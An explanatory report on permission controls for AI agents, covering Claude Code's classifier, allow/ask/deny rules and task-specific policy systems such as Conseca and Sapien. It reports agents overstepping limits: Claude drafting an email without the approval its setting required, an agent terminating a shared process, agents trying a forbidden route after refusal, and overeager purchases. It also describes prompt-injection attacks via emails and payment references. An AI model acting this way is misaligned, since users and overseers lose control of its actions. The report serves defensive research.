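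The risk of some commands depends on the state of the repository. For example, `git reset --hard` discards uncommitted changes, so it may destroy a day's work, but it is harmless if there are no such changes. Claude Code now runs `git status` itself before a command like this and shows the classifier whether there is uncommitted work. This is effectively a tool result, but it comes from a program that Claude Code controls and covers only that one fact, so there is little opportunity to use it to persuade the classifier.

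Apollo then tested the new version on attacks that Anthropic had never received. It caught about half of the attacks that the old version had missed, and missed about 2% of those that the old version had caught. Across both sets of attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

The result on unseen attacks is good evidence that Anthropic did more than patch specific examples. But the company doesn't report how the changes affected the false-positive rate on the same kind of traffic, and a classifier that had just become stricter would also have missed fewer attacks. The added context was the main change but not the only one, so it may not account for the whole improvement. Anthropic also says the attacks were more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted, and warns against reading 7% as the miss rate in ordinary use.

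Supplying verified facts is harder when the classifier can't read tool results. Anthropic announced in August that the classifier checks whether a push goes to a public, private or trusted repository. According to Anthropic's configuration guide, the classifier assumes a repository is private unless its host and name indicate otherwise or the conversation contains evidence the classifier can read. If the agent runs `gh repo view`, a command that shows whether a GitHub repository is public, the classifier doesn't see the answer because it is in the tool result. The user can solve this by stating that the repository is public. Organizations can also write a script that attaches a note to the tool result, and the classifier reads the note as information from the application. The script's author has to keep untrusted text out of the note.

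### Declaring the trust boundary

A model can't determine in advance which systems belong to the user. By default, Claude Code's classifier trusts only the working directory and the remote repositories that the user had configured for it before the session started. If the agent adds a remote or changes the address of an existing one during the session, the classifier treats the new destination as external. It also treats cloud storage owned by the user's company as external until someone lists it as trusted, so the default settings block some routine work.

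An organization declares the rest of its trust boundary in a setting called `autoMode.environment`. The entries are ordinary sentences, written as if describing the company's systems to a new engineer. They can give background, such as the company's cloud provider, name trusted repositories, internal domains and storage, and identify sensitive data and production systems. Anthropic suggests starting with the organization's code-hosting accounts and main internal services, because these entries resolve the most common false positives.

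Trust in a destination covers only sending data there. An agent that may upload files to a trusted storage bucket may not delete the bucket on that basis. Some kinds of data also need more than a trusted destination. For example, confidential code may go in a private repository, but the repository being private isn't enough to allow passwords or personal data.

The sensitivity settings start with rough guesses. For instance, the classifier treats any host with "prod" in its name as a sensitive target. Once the organization lists its production systems, that list replaces the guess, so a production system left off by mistake is no longer treated as sensitive, even if its name contains "prod".

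The classifier ignores `autoMode` settings in the project folder, because a downloaded repository or a build step could otherwise add exceptions. But it does read the project's CLAUDE.md, so some text from a downloaded repository can still reach it. Developers can add personal entries to the organization's settings but can't remove the organization's. A developer's exception can still override the organization's ordinary block rules, so an organization that wants a firm limit needs a deny rule, which applies before the classifier runs.

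Claude Code can draft the entries. A setup command reads the project's files and remotes, and collects the hosts and storage buckets that appear in the agent's recent commands. Some of these sources are untrusted, so the draft can't be trusted until the user has reviewed it. The user must accept or discard the whole draft at once, but can edit single entries afterwards. Because people readily approve permission prompts, an organization with sensitive systems would do better to write the entries itself.

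### Snowflake's trials

In October 2026, Snowflake, a cloud data company, said trials of its own detector showed that context improves accuracy. A small model screens each trajectory. A stronger reasoning model then reviews the flagged ones with additional context, such as the person's role and the scope of their authorization.

Over three weeks, Snowflake ran the detector on about 6,000 sessions from staff who were testing the company's security by attacking it. The detector initially found potentially risky activity from every participant, but it issued no alerts once it took the authorized scope of their testing into account. In a separate trial with about 12,000 trajectories from engineering staff, it flagged three people. One was a real case in which an agent had terminated a process for all users of a cloud workspace. The other two were cases of software development that resembled network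 scanning.

This is a vendor's account of its own product, and it doesn't compare accuracy with and without the added context. The second stage also uses a stronger model, which may explain some of the cleared alerts. Snowflake reports no cases in which a security tester exceeded their authorization. A detector that cleared everyone with a testing role would miss such cases, yet it would have produced the same result in the first trial.

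Snowflake's *Beyond the Prompt* offers better evidence that many actions look dangerous only out of context. The company reviewed 610 sessions that its detector had flagged and found that 561 (92%) were authorized engineering or security work. It confirmed 21 detections, classed 2 as candidates and marked 26 as needing more context. Neither the agent's technique nor the model's confidence was a good substitute for knowing the circumstances. Because the review covered only flagged sessions, it provides no estimate of how many dangerous ones the detector missed.

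Snowflake also limits what its models receive to protect privacy. Software replaces identities with aliases and removes sensitive data. If a final scan still finds sensitive data, the session fails and none of it goes to the model. The company now plans to give more prominence to evidence about ownership, authorization, requested scope and the effect of the action before the detector escalates a case.

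## Where do fixed, hand-written rules fail?

A hand-written permission rule uses much less context than the reviewing models in Claude Code and Codex. Someone writes the rule before the task starts, and a program compares each tool call with it. The program has access to the tool's name, its arguments and a few facts about the computer, such as the agent's working folder, but not to the user's request.

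### Allow, ask and deny

In Claude Code, a rule names a tool and usually adds a pattern in parentheses:

| Scope | Example | What it matches |
|---|---|---|
| Whole tool | `WebFetch` | Every web page the agent tries to fetch |
| Command | `Bash(npm test *)` | The shell command `npm test`, with or without further arguments |
| Path | `Read(~/.ssh/**)` | Reading anything in the folder where the user keeps login keys |
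| Domain | `WebFetch(domain:github.com)` | Pages on github.com, but not on its subdomains |

In Claude Code, an allow rule lets a matching call run without a prompt, an ask rule prompts the user first, and a deny rule blocks the call. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, and the first match decides, even if a later rule is more specific. If a company denies `Bash(aws *)`, which covers every command for Amazon's cloud, an allow rule for the harmless `aws s3 ls` has no effect.

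The agent software described in Docker's *Permissions* checks rules in a different order from Claude Code, starting with deny, then allow, then ask. A call that matches both an allow rule and an ask rule would therefore run there without a prompt, whereas Claude Code would prompt the user.

Claude Code also makes allow rules harder to match than deny rules, so it is more likely to prompt the user or block an ambiguous call than to approve it silently. When the agent joins several commands together, an allow rule must cover every part, but a deny rule needs to match only one. If a path links to another file, an allow rule applies only when it matches both the link and the file, while a deny rule applies when it matches either.

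*Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol et al., 2026) compared the source code of eleven coding agents and found large differences in their rule systems. A Codex rule can include examples of commands that it should and shouldn't match, and Codex checks the rule against them when it loads the rule file. Mistral Vibe asks before writing to sensitive files such as .env, even if the user has chosen a profile that approves other edits. Hermes has twelve patterns for catastrophic commands, such as erasing a disk, and blocks them even when the user has turned approvals off. Pi runs its built-in tools without permission checks. According to its documentation, people could easily mistake a partial sandbox for a real security boundary.

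### What fixed rules do well

Fixed rules are predictable and easy to inspect. They are also fast, because matching a call against a pattern doesn't require a language model. A team can store the rules with its code, where colleagues can review each change.

Fixed rules also can't be persuaded, because they don't interpret text. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) describes a system in which a model reads the task and proposes permissions, and fixed prohibitions then remove dangerous combinations. A deceptive task description can mislead the model, but it can't change the prohibitions, which depend only on the permissions and the sensitivity of the data. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) reviews 39 papers, including one reporting that a strict policy checked before each tool call cut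 attackers' success from 74.6% to 0%. That figure is hard to interpret without a false-positive rate.

A ban written in the agent's instruction file has none of these strengths. According to Anthropic's documentation, instructions in CLAUDE.md shape what Claude tries to do but don't change what Claude Code allows. Dhuri (2026) compared the two kinds of control in *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*. He gave coding agents a 278-word rules file and put a gate, a filter that doesn't use a model, in front of a mock web service. The tasks tempted three of the agents to cross a boundary, for example by using an old route marked "do not use" after their request on the approved route was refused.

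With the gate in place, the agents tried to cross these boundaries in 5 of 90 runs (3 without the rules file and 2 with it). The gate blocked all 11 of their requests, though that is a very small number of attempts. Without the gate, and with a neutral file in place of the rules, forbidden requests reached the service in 7 of 45 runs. Because of an error in the test script, the rules file was never tested without the gate at these boundaries, so Dhuri can't say whether it would have worked alone.

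Prose rules can also conflict. In the same experiment, the file told agents to do exactly what the task asked, but also to add a safeguard against duplicate requests, even though the tasks didn't call for one. Three agents followed the task. Codex followed the safeguard rule, and its score on hidden tests fell from 99.0% to 67.7%. Permission rules can conflict too, but a fixed order determines which one applies.

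### Security rules that don't fit a pattern

Many of the limits that developers want are hard to express as permission rules. In *When "Do Not" Is Not deny*, Yan (2026) studied 870 security rules that developers had written in public CLAUDE.md files, and Claude Sonnet 5 judged that 144 of them had a matching built-in control in Claude Code. Yan searched GitHub in August 2026 and kept 481 of the 647 repositories examined, leaving out copies of other projects, very short files and files that weren't mainly in English. A program then extracted every line or sentence that contained a word such as "must", "never" or "only", and Claude Sonnet 5 picked out the security rules from the resulting 4,661 candidates.

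A control matched only if it covered the whole rule, including the action, the target, the condition that makes the action wrong and the person who has to approve it. A control that would also block many safe actions did not match. Yan excluded hooks, which are checks that developers can attach to tool calls, because hooks need extra code or a model's judgment.

Two security practitioners then labeled 180 of the candidates without seeing the model's answers or each other's. The model had classed 60 of these as unrelated to security, 60 as security rules without a matching control and 60 as security rules with one. Both practitioners considered 115 of the 180 to be security rules, and for 111 of those they agreed on whether a control matched. They resolved their disagreements using a reference table of Claude Code's controls.

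The share of rules with a matching control depends heavily on what counts as a match. The model's figure was 16.6%. One practitioner's labels gave 14.3% under a looser standard, which required only that a control could target the rule's command, path or domain. Under the strict standard, the estimate was 4.4% (95% confidence interval 2.6% to 6.7%). Yan treats this as the main result and gives the overall range as about 4% to 16%.

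The strict figure is lower than the model's because the practitioners accepted only 35% of the matches the model had found and also recognized security rules it had missed. Scaling their labels up to all the candidates gives about 50 matches among roughly 1,160 rules.

Yan sorts the model's mistaken matches into four kinds. In some, the rule has a condition that a pattern can't encode. One file says to run `npm publish`, which releases a software package to the public, only when cutting a release. The command is the same whether or not a release is due, so a deny rule would block legitimate releases and an allow rule would permit accidental ones. Another file says that only the user may merge changes into the main branch, but a permission rule can't distinguish merges the user wants from those the agent decides on.

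Other rules, such as the common "never commit secrets", concern content rather than location. Claude Code can match the commit command and file names, but none of its built-in controls scans a commit for passwords. A rule against logging customers' bank details or locations has the same problem.

In a third group, authorization depends on meaning or on the state of a system. One developer wrote that the backend may read a value called `portfolio.locked_amount` but never write it. A path rule can protect a whole file, but it can't distinguish new code that reads the value from new code that changes it. Another rule allows the agent to delete a team only after all its members have shut down, but Claude Code doesn't have that information when it checks the call.

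The remaining mismatches involve data flow, as in the rule "only LLM API calls leave the network". A list of approved domains restricts where the agent can connect, but not what it sends there.

The line between a match and a mismatch is sometimes debatable. Yan counts "commit and push only when asked" as a match, because an ask rule can make the user confirm every commit and push. Yan counts the `npm publish` rule as a mismatch, though an ask rule would let the user confirm every release in much the same way. In both cases, the ask rule leaves the decision to a person who knows the context.

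Rule-based detectors might still be able to check many of these rules, despite the low match rate. When the model sorted the 870 rules by what enforcing them would take, it classified 51% as checkable by custom code, 21% as needing open-ended judgment and 11% as depending on information unavailable at the time of the check. A scanner that looks for passwords in a commit is an example of such code. Nobody checked these labels by hand, however, and Yan warns against treating the 51% as the share that more code could cover.

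A developer can't easily tell which rules in CLAUDE.md a control will enforce, because the wording gives little indication and Claude Code doesn't report it. Even rules with a matching control may offer weak protection, since lists of forbidden commands are often incomplete. Yan quotes a finding that 69.0% to 98.6% of these lists are fragile. For limits that must hold, Anthropic recommends a sandbox, which works regardless of how the agent writes a command.

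The study has several limits. The extraction program found only 63 of 95 security rules in a manual check of 50 files, and the ones it missed might match at a different rate. The files aren't a random sample, because GitHub's search returns at most 1,000 results, ranked by relevance. Of the repositories, 58% had no stars, GitHub's measure of popularity. In a second collection of CLAUDE.md files, the model's estimate of the match rate was 25.1% instead of 16.6%. The choice of file may also bias the result downward, because a developer who has already set up a deny rule has less reason to repeat the ban in CLAUDE.md. The study measured only whether a control existed, not whether anyone had switched it on or whether teams enforced their rules in some other way.

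### What people do with rules

None of the enforcement mechanisms in Rashidi's review deals with mistakes by the person who writes the policy. This omission seems serious given Anthropic's usage figures. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a Bash allow rule by hand. Anthropic reports that 5% allowed any shell command and another 43% had a rule for an interpreter such as Python. An interpreter rule is almost as broad, because a Python program can do nearly anything a shell command can.

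Anthropic doesn't make clear whether these percentages cover all users or only those with a rule. If they cover all users, almost everyone who wrote an allow rule wrote a very broad one. If they cover only users with a rule, about half did. Either way, many users have rules that approve dangerous commands along with routine ones. A quarter of interactive sessions also started in a mode that skips all permission prompts.

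Auto mode ignores these broad allow rules because they would let commands bypass the classifier. The rules take effect again when the user leaves auto mode. Anthropic published the figures while arguing for auto mode as the default, and doesn't report how often broad rules led to harm.

People without programming experience may use rules differently. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 American adults who didn't work in software supervised an assistant through a simulated day. Of the 18 actions the assistant attempted, 11 were necessary for its tasks and 7 were overeager, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass that nobody had asked for.

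Participants worked under one of three systems. One group approved or refused every action. For the second group, a model had decided in advance which actions to allow and which to refer to the participant, and it referred all seven overeager ones. The third group wrote its own policy, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. Actions outside these categories ran automatically.

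| | Approve every action | Model review | Own policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overeager actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Overeager actions approved when prompted | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Time per person, including writing rules | 142.1 s | 120.0 s | 128.8 s |

People who wrote their own rules blocked the fewest overeager actions. After statistical adjustment, their blocking rate was 20.1 percentage points lower than that of people who were asked to approve every action, and 14.5 points lower than that of people with model review. Only the first difference remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Most necessary actions went ahead in all three groups. Writing rules cut the number of prompts from 18.0 to 10.9, but it didn't reliably save time over a single day. Longer use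 could save more time, since people write their rules only once.

Participants left most decisions to be made at a prompt, choosing "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. Of the 148 overeager actions that went ahead in this group, participants approved 133 at a prompt, and 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule.

Choosing "ask" was reasonable for most categories, because they contained both necessary and overeager actions. "Delete something", for example, covered moving a promotional email to the trash, which the task required, and permanently deleting an old work timesheet, which it didn't. A participant who chose "never" for all four categories would have stopped all seven overeager actions, but also six of the eleven necessary ones. No combination of "allow" and "never" could have stopped every overeager action while allowing every necessary one.

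That doesn't explain the choices about private information. Both actions in that category, reading bank transactions and reading private messages, were overeager, so "never" would have blocked only overeager actions. Yet 23 of 35 participants chose "ask", although they couldn't know in advance which actions the category would contain. Some also changed their minds at the prompt. In 56 cases, the assistant asked about an overeager action of a type that the participant had earlier said it should never take, and participants approved 24 of these actions.

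It is unclear why this group approved so often. Selection may explain part of the difference in approval rates, since participants who chose "never" did not see prompts for the actions they objected to most. But selection can't explain why the group blocked fewer overeager actions overall, because that figure includes the actions their rules blocked automatically.

The experiment also can't separate the effect of writing rules from the effect of having only four broad categories. The participants had no real money or data at stake. More than half of the third group joined in a later recruitment round without random assignment, although the gap was similar among those who had joined earlier.

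### Who writes the rules, and when

Most research proposals still rely on users to write or choose rules. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) reviews 21 systems that let permissions vary from one user to another. Users describe what they want in ordinary language in six of these systems and choose from fixed options, as with phone permissions, in five; one system allows both. Three use security labels, such as "public" and "private", two accept structured rules, and one lets users write any program. In the other five, users provide no rules, and a model predicts the policy, usually from the request and the state of the task.

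Users may also need to revise a rule when circumstances change, but only six of the 21 systems clearly let them change or withdraw a permission later. Two of those six allow changes only between sessions. Another two update the policy when the user approves or refuses an action, and the user cannot prevent or undo the update, so one decision can affect later situations where it no longer makes sense.

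The researchers also tested five commercial agents in May and June 2026: Claude, Claude Cowork, Codex, and ChatGPT in chat and agent modes. All except ChatGPT's agent mode relied at least partly on asking the user for permission during the task. In chat mode, ChatGPT asked every time an action needed permission, and users couldn't approve any actions in advance. The researchers found no way to set permissions in agent mode, which controls a remote browser.

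The Claude chatbot created an email draft without asking, even though its "Needs approval" setting was on. When the researchers asked why, Claude said it had inferred permission from their request. Even if that inference was reasonable, a user who chose the setting would have expected a prompt, and the only stricter option was to block the tool. The researchers reproduced the behavior at least three times and reported it to Anthropic in July. They could observe these products only from the outside, and the companies may have changed them since.

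Fixed rules can fail because people usually write them before they know what they will ask the agent to do. This causes less trouble with an ordinary program, whose developers know its purpose and can limit it accordingly. Tiffany and colleagues point out that the only purpose anyone can fix in advance for a general-purpose agent is to do what the user asks, which is too broad to produce a useful rule about sending money. Once the user has asked for a refund or an inbox summary, the purpose is specific enough to base a rule on.

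## Can rules be written afresh for each task?

A language model can write rules for a single request, and an ordinary program can enforce them. Tsai and Bagdasarian call this contextual agent security. The model interprets the request once, before the agent reads any email or web page that might contain an attack. After that, the checks are as predictable as those of a hand-written rule. The weak point is the model, because the program will strictly enforce its rules even if they rest on a misunderstanding of the request.

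### Conseca's policies

The model in Tsai and Bagdasarian's system Conseca receives the user's request, the documentation of the agent's tools and any context the developer has chosen to trust. In their tests, the trusted context included the date, the user's name, the email addresses in the mailbox, and the names of files and folders, but not the contents of emails or files. Trusting more context allows tighter rules. A model that knows which addresses exist can limit messages to one team's address, while one that doesn't might have to allow every address at the company. But trusted context can also carry an attack, since even an email address can be long enough to hold an injected instruction.

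For each tool, the policy states whether the agent may call it, what conditions the arguments must meet, and why. In one example, a user named Alice asks the agent to go through her unread work emails and respond to the urgent ones. The policy includes these two entries:

| Tool | Allowed | Conditions | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| `send_email` | Yes | The sender contains "alice", the recipient has a work.com address, and the subject contains "urgent" | The task requires replies to urgent work emails |
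| `delete_email` | No | None | The task involves no deletion |

When a call breaks a condition, the program blocks it and gives the agent the reason, so that the agent can try something else. After about ten failures in a row, the agent gives up.

The example also shows how rough such a policy can be. It should depend on whether the incoming email is urgent, but it tests only the subject line of the reply. It would block a reply titled "Re: server down" and allow an unprompted message to any colleague if the subject contained "urgent". The conditions are regular expressions (text patterns), which can easily match more than the writer intended. The pattern "alice", for instance, matches any sender whose name contains those letters.

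Tsai and Bagdasarian tested Conseca on 20 tasks, such as removing duplicate files and emailing a report about them. They ran each task five times under each of four policies, with an agent based on Gemini 1.5 Pro:

| Policy | Average tasks completed | Blocked inappropriate actions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.0 of 20 | No |
| Permissive (everything except deletion) | 12.2 of 20 | No |
| Restrictive (no changes of any kind) | 0 of 20 | Yes |
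| Conseca | 12.0 of 20 | Yes |

The restrictive policy could only score zero, because every task required the agent to write something. Compared with the permissive policy, which is a more useful baseline, Conseca completed about as many tasks and also blocked the inappropriate action. However, the last column is based on a single case, the planted email about forwarding security messages. Conseca blocked the forwarding in every task except "perform the tasks in urgent emails". Some tasks failed because Conseca's policy blocked steps that were convenient but not strictly necessary, such as creating an empty summary file before filling it.

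Google has since added the idea to Gemini CLI, its command-line agent. The setting `security.enableConseca`, which is off by default, uses a language model to write and enforce policies based on the user's prompt.

### Why a policy needs memory

Conseca checks each call without considering what the agent has already done or found out. That makes it impossible to write a tight policy for "refund the person who sent me money last week". Suppose Ann sent the money in one case and Ben in another. The request, the tools and the trusted context are the same in both cases, so the model has no basis for writing different policies. A policy that lets the agent finish the task in both cases has to allow payments to both people. Since anyone could have sent the money, the policy has to allow payments to anyone.

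In the earlier notation, Conseca computes f(a, u), where *u* is the request and the trusted context. But the deciding fact is in *h*, the results of the agent's earlier calls. A policy that also uses *h*, and so computes f(a, u, h), is called stateful.

One way to bring in *h* is to rewrite the policy as the agent learns more. In *Progent* (2025), a model sets restrictions based on the user's request, then decides after a tool call whether the result requires an update. Once the agent has listed the user's transactions, the model could add the payer's account to the policy. But the model that writes the rules now reads text written by outsiders, so a thief could send a small payment with instructions in the reference line. Progent uses one prompt to decide on an update and another to make it, so an attacker has to get past both. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography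 to AI* (2026) points out that the defense still depends on a model filtering out malicious instructions, and that an update could loosen the policy by mistake.

### How Sapien writes a stateful policy

Sapien, which Tiffany and colleagues at Google and the University of Massachusetts Amherst described in October 2026, normally keeps outside text away from the policy writer. A model receives only the request and the tool documentation. It drafts a policy, then checks the draft against a list of common errors and corrects it. The policy can refer to results that don't exist yet. In simplified form, a policy for the refund could be:

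`list_transactions@past . send_money(recipient=PREDICATE(paid_me), amount=PREDICATE(was_received))`

The dot means "and then", so the agent has to list the transactions before it can send money. `@past` stores the list under the name "past". The model also wrote `paid_me` and `was_received`, short Python functions that check whether the proposed recipient and amount appear in last week's part of the stored list. The contents of the list affect which payments pass, but they can't change the rule.

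The rule still allows more than the user asked for. If two people sent money last week, the agent could refund either of them. Because each function checks only one argument, the agent could also send one person the amount the other had paid.

Besides fixing an order, a policy can offer a choice between calls, allow a call to be repeated, or let the steps of two subtasks mix in any way that keeps each subtask's own order. The last option is useful because agents often work on several things at once, and there would quickly be too many possible orders to list.

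Some requests don't specify what the agent will have to do. If a user writes "Do the tasks on my TODO list" and gives a web address, a policy written in advance would have to allow almost anything after the agent opened the page. Sapien at first allows the agent only to open that page and leaves the rest of the policy blank. Once the page has loaded, the policy writer receives its contents and writes the rest. If the page lists forwarding an invoice and emailing Alice a summary, the new part of the policy allows one forwarded email and one message to Alice.

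This seems to break the rule that the policy writer never reads outside text. Tiffany and colleagues argue that it doesn't, because the user has delegated the choice of tasks to the page, as if its contents were part of the request. Anyone who can edit the list can add a malicious task without needing a prompt injection. The argument is convincing for a list that only the user can edit, but weaker for a request such as "follow the instructions in this notice", where the user may not know who wrote the notice.

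Code can't check some conditions, such as whether an email faithfully summarizes a document. For these, the policy can put a yes-or-no question to a language model, which receives only the document and the draft email, not the whole record of the session. Text in the document might trick the model into answering yes, but the other conditions would still limit the agent to sending one email, to Alice's address.

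### Tracking two tasks in one inbox

Sapien enforces a policy by turning it into an automaton, a set of states connected by the calls that the policy permits. Each state represents a stage of the task. One call can fit several parts of the policy, so Sapien tracks every state the agent could be in until later calls rule some of them out.

Tiffany and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that has to forward an invoice from a company called Acme to the accounting department and answer a question from Bob. For each task, the agent searches the inbox and then acts on an email. The policy doesn't restrict the search terms, since the agent might look for the invoice by searching for "Acme" or "invoice". It checks only that the agent forwards or answers the right email and that this email came up in the matching search.

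| Call | What Sapien considers possible afterwards |
|---|---|
| 1. Search for "Bob" | A: this was the search for the invoice. B: this was the search for Bob's question |
| 2. Search for "Acme" | A: search 1 was for the invoice and search 2 for Bob's question. B: the reverse |
| 3. Forward email 9 | Only B, because email 9 is an Acme invoice from search 2 |
| 4. Reply to email 7 | B, with both tasks complete |

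After the first search, a person would guess from the word "Bob" which task the agent was working on. Sapien doesn't interpret the search term, so it keeps both possibilities, versions A and B. After the second search, the searching is complete in both versions, but they differ on which results belong to which task. At the third call, Sapien checks whether email 9 is an Acme invoice among the results assigned to the invoice task. This is true only in version B, so Sapien drops version A. It then checks the reply to email 7 against the results of the first search.

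If a hijacked agent tried to forward email 7 to accounting at step 3, Sapien would block the call because neither version allows it. Sapien would also block a second forwarded email after step 3. But it would block a third search after step 2 too, even if the first two had missed the invoice, because this policy allows only one search for each task.

### What a hijacked agent could still do

Most security tests plant prompt injections in the material an agent reads and count how often the attack succeeds. A low success rate may only mean that the agent ignored the injection, which leaves the policy untested. Tiffany and colleagues therefore assumed that the attacker already controlled the agent and could make it propose any tool call. They counted an attack as ruled out only if the policy permitted no sequence of calls that would achieve the attacker's goal. They also assumed that the attacker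 could fool every model that answered a yes-or-no question, and that any part of the policy filled in from text the attacker could influence would permit everything. They trusted only the model that wrote the policy, as long as its input was clean.

To decide each case, they first checked whether the policy forbade a tool that the attack needed. They then replayed a known attack where one existed, and had another model search for a way past the policy. They judged the remaining cases by hand.

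The tests used two existing benchmarks. AgentDojo has 97 short tasks involving email, Slack, travel and banking, and pairing them with its attack goals gave 949 cases. Toolathlon has 108 longer tasks and more than 600 tools. It has no attack goals, so the researchers wrote 212 that misuse the tools and data each task needs. For comparison, they had a model write a list of allowed tools for each task, with no conditions on the tools' arguments or order. The table shows the share of attacks that each approach ruled out. Because of the cost, they tested three of the models on only 20 Toolathlon tasks, with 40 attacks.

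| Model | AgentDojo, tool list | AgentDojo, Sapien | Toolathlon (40 attacks), tool list | Toolathlon (40 attacks), Sapien |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 86.4% | 93.4% | 30.0% | 67.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 85.8% | 94.8% | 22.5% | 85.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 86.8% | 95.2% | 30.0% | 62.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.7% | 93.2% | 35.0% | 77.5% |

Sapien ruled out 64.6% of the 212 Toolathlon attacks, which ran only with Gemini 3.8 Flash, and the tool list ruled out 32.4%. The tool list does well on AgentDojo because many of the attacks there need a tool unrelated to the user's task. It does badly on Toolathlon because the attacks use the same tools as the task, so memory and conditions on arguments matter much more. Toolathlon is therefore the better guide to cases like the refund, where the theft and the legitimate payment use the same tool.

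These results don't show how much Sapien improves on Conseca. The tool list imitates Conseca's approach, but Conseca's policies also restrict arguments, so they would probably have ruled out more attacks. The percentages also don't predict how often attacks would succeed in practice, since many agents would ignore the injection, yet the score without a policy is 0% by definition.

More than 80% of the attacks that remained possible on each benchmark depended on meaning. In one Toolathlon task, the agent compiles interview feedback into a file, and the attacker wants a rejected candidate to look like a strong hire. The policy has to let the agent write to that file, and code can't tell whether the contents are true. Another 16% of the remaining attacks on AgentDojo exploited tools that only read data. The policies often left these tools unrestricted so the agent could explore, which also let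 it visit an attacker's web page.

The rest were possible because the model had written a looser policy than it could have. On Toolathlon, where these made up 16% of the remaining attacks, a policy often named the folder the agent could write to but not the file, so other files in the folder were exposed. On AgentDojo, one policy specified which scheduled payment the agent could change but not who the new recipient could be. Another misspelled an argument's name, which left the real argument without any condition. Comparing the policy with the tool documentation would have caught that error.

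### The cost in tasks and time

When there was no attacker, agents using Sapien completed 1 to 5 fewer of the 97 AgentDojo tasks than agents with no policy, depending on the model. With the tool list, they completed 0 to 2 fewer. On the 20 Toolathlon tasks, the four models together completed 43 of 80 runs with Sapien and 45 without a policy.

A more detailed policy can sometimes preserve more useful work than a simple one. In an AgentDojo task, a user asked the agent to carry out a to-do list that had arrived by email. The list of allowed tools left out `send_email`, because the user hadn't mentioned sending anything and an unrestricted email tool could leak data. Completing the to-do list required a reply, so the task failed. Sapien allowed an email only after the agent had read the to-do list, and only to the person who had sent it.

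The number of blocked calls is a rough measure of how often Sapien disrupts an agent's work. In the full Toolathlon run, it blocked 233 calls across 108 tasks, and the agent found a permitted alternative within one retry 84% of the time. It blocked calls less often on AgentDojo, 54 in 388 runs, but only 17 of those blocks were followed by a permitted call. Of the 20 runs with a blocked call, 11 failed. Most of these blocks affected the one call that completed the task, such as updating a payment, so the agent had no alternative. Nobody was attacking the agents in these runs, so many of the blocks were probably false positives, though some may have stopped mistakes by the agents.

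The delay is a bigger problem. Toolathlon tasks took an average of 679 seconds with Sapien and 548 without a policy. On AgentDojo, where tasks are short, the average rose from 12–62 seconds to 66–144, mostly because writing the policy took 43 to 100 seconds. Few people would wait that long for an agent to answer an email. Tiffany and colleagues suggest reusing policies for similar tasks and letting the agent start while the model is still writing the later parts of the policy.

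Smaller models could also help. *CAPMAS* (2026) trains one to predict which permissions a request needs, choosing at most 10 of 3,176 tools. On synthetic requests, its best version chose exactly the right set about 91% of the time and took 17 milliseconds. The output is much closer to a list of allowed tools than to a Sapien policy, so it would not by itself ensure that a refund goes to the person who paid.

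### How generated policies go wrong

The policy writer has to guess what the agent will find. In one AgentDojo task, the user mentioned the "London Luxury Hotel" and the policy required that name, but the database listed the hotel as "London Luxury", so Sapien blocked the agent even though it had the right hotel. Hiding the data protects the policy writer from injection but makes mistakes like this more likely. A policy can also forbid a lookup that turns out to be necessary, or a workaround the agent needs when a tool breaks.

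The yes-or-no questions can cause similar trouble when the model reads the request too literally. One user asked the agent to update a "standing order" for rent, but the bank's system had stored it as a one-time payment. The model rejected the update because a one-time payment isn't a standing order.

*Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (Tu and Tu, 2026) cites a benchmark in which leading models had to set an agent's permissions before it started. The models withheld some access that the task needed and granted some that it didn't. Making such a model more cautious or more generous overall would reduce one kind of error but increase the other.

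Vague requests cause a different problem, because an accurate policy for one has to allow many actions. If a user says "handle my inbox", almost any action on an email could be part of the task. If the user says "reply to Bob" and two people called Bob have written, Sapien allows a reply to either, even if one of them is an attacker. Sapien has no step for asking the user what the request means.

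PAuth, the system presented in *Beyond OAuth* (Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), asks the user in such cases. Each online service, such as a bank, uses a language model to translate the user's request into a short program, and uses that program to derive the exact call it expects. For the request "refund that 10.00 I just got from my friend", the bank looks for an incoming payment of 10.00 and accepts a refund only to its sender. The services sign their results, so a hijacked agent can't invent a payment. When a service can't work out a value from the request, it asks the user to approve the call.

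Sharma and colleagues tested PAuth on 100 tasks, mostly adapted from AgentDojo. With the original wording, PAuth let 71 through without asking the user. The other 29 were too vague or referred to something the services couldn't check, such as adding a new colleague to "the necessary channels". After the researchers reworded those requests, for instance by naming the channels, all 100 went through. PAuth also stopped all 634 calls that departed from the task, for example by changing an amount or a recipient, and referred them to the user.

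The perfect scores apply to fully specified requests, which people rarely write. The agent would often do the rewording and ask the user to confirm it, so a hijacked agent could insert the wrong recipient, and the user might not notice. Precise wording doesn't remove every ambiguity either. The bank's rule for the refund picks the first incoming payment of 10.00 that it finds, so a stranger who had sent the same amount could receive the money instead of the friend.

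*MasDrift* (2026) also defaults to asking the user, but only when the policy itself is defective. Its policy writer must give every tool exactly one rule, which allows the tool without approval, allows it only after the user approves, or forbids it. If a rule is missing or malformed, the agent needs the user's confirmation before using that tool. This catches errors of form, but a well-formed rule based on a misreading of the request would still take effect.

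Finally, a policy that matches the request perfectly can still permit harm if the request itself is harmful or mistaken. Sapien checks whether an action is within the task, not how much harm it would do if the request were mistaken, so it would allow an agent to write a scam email or delete the wrong file if the user asked for it. Tiffany and colleagues leave scams to the model's own safety training. They suggest a separate confirmation step for large payments and irreversible deletions, because one can't tell from the request alone how much risk the user is willing to accept.

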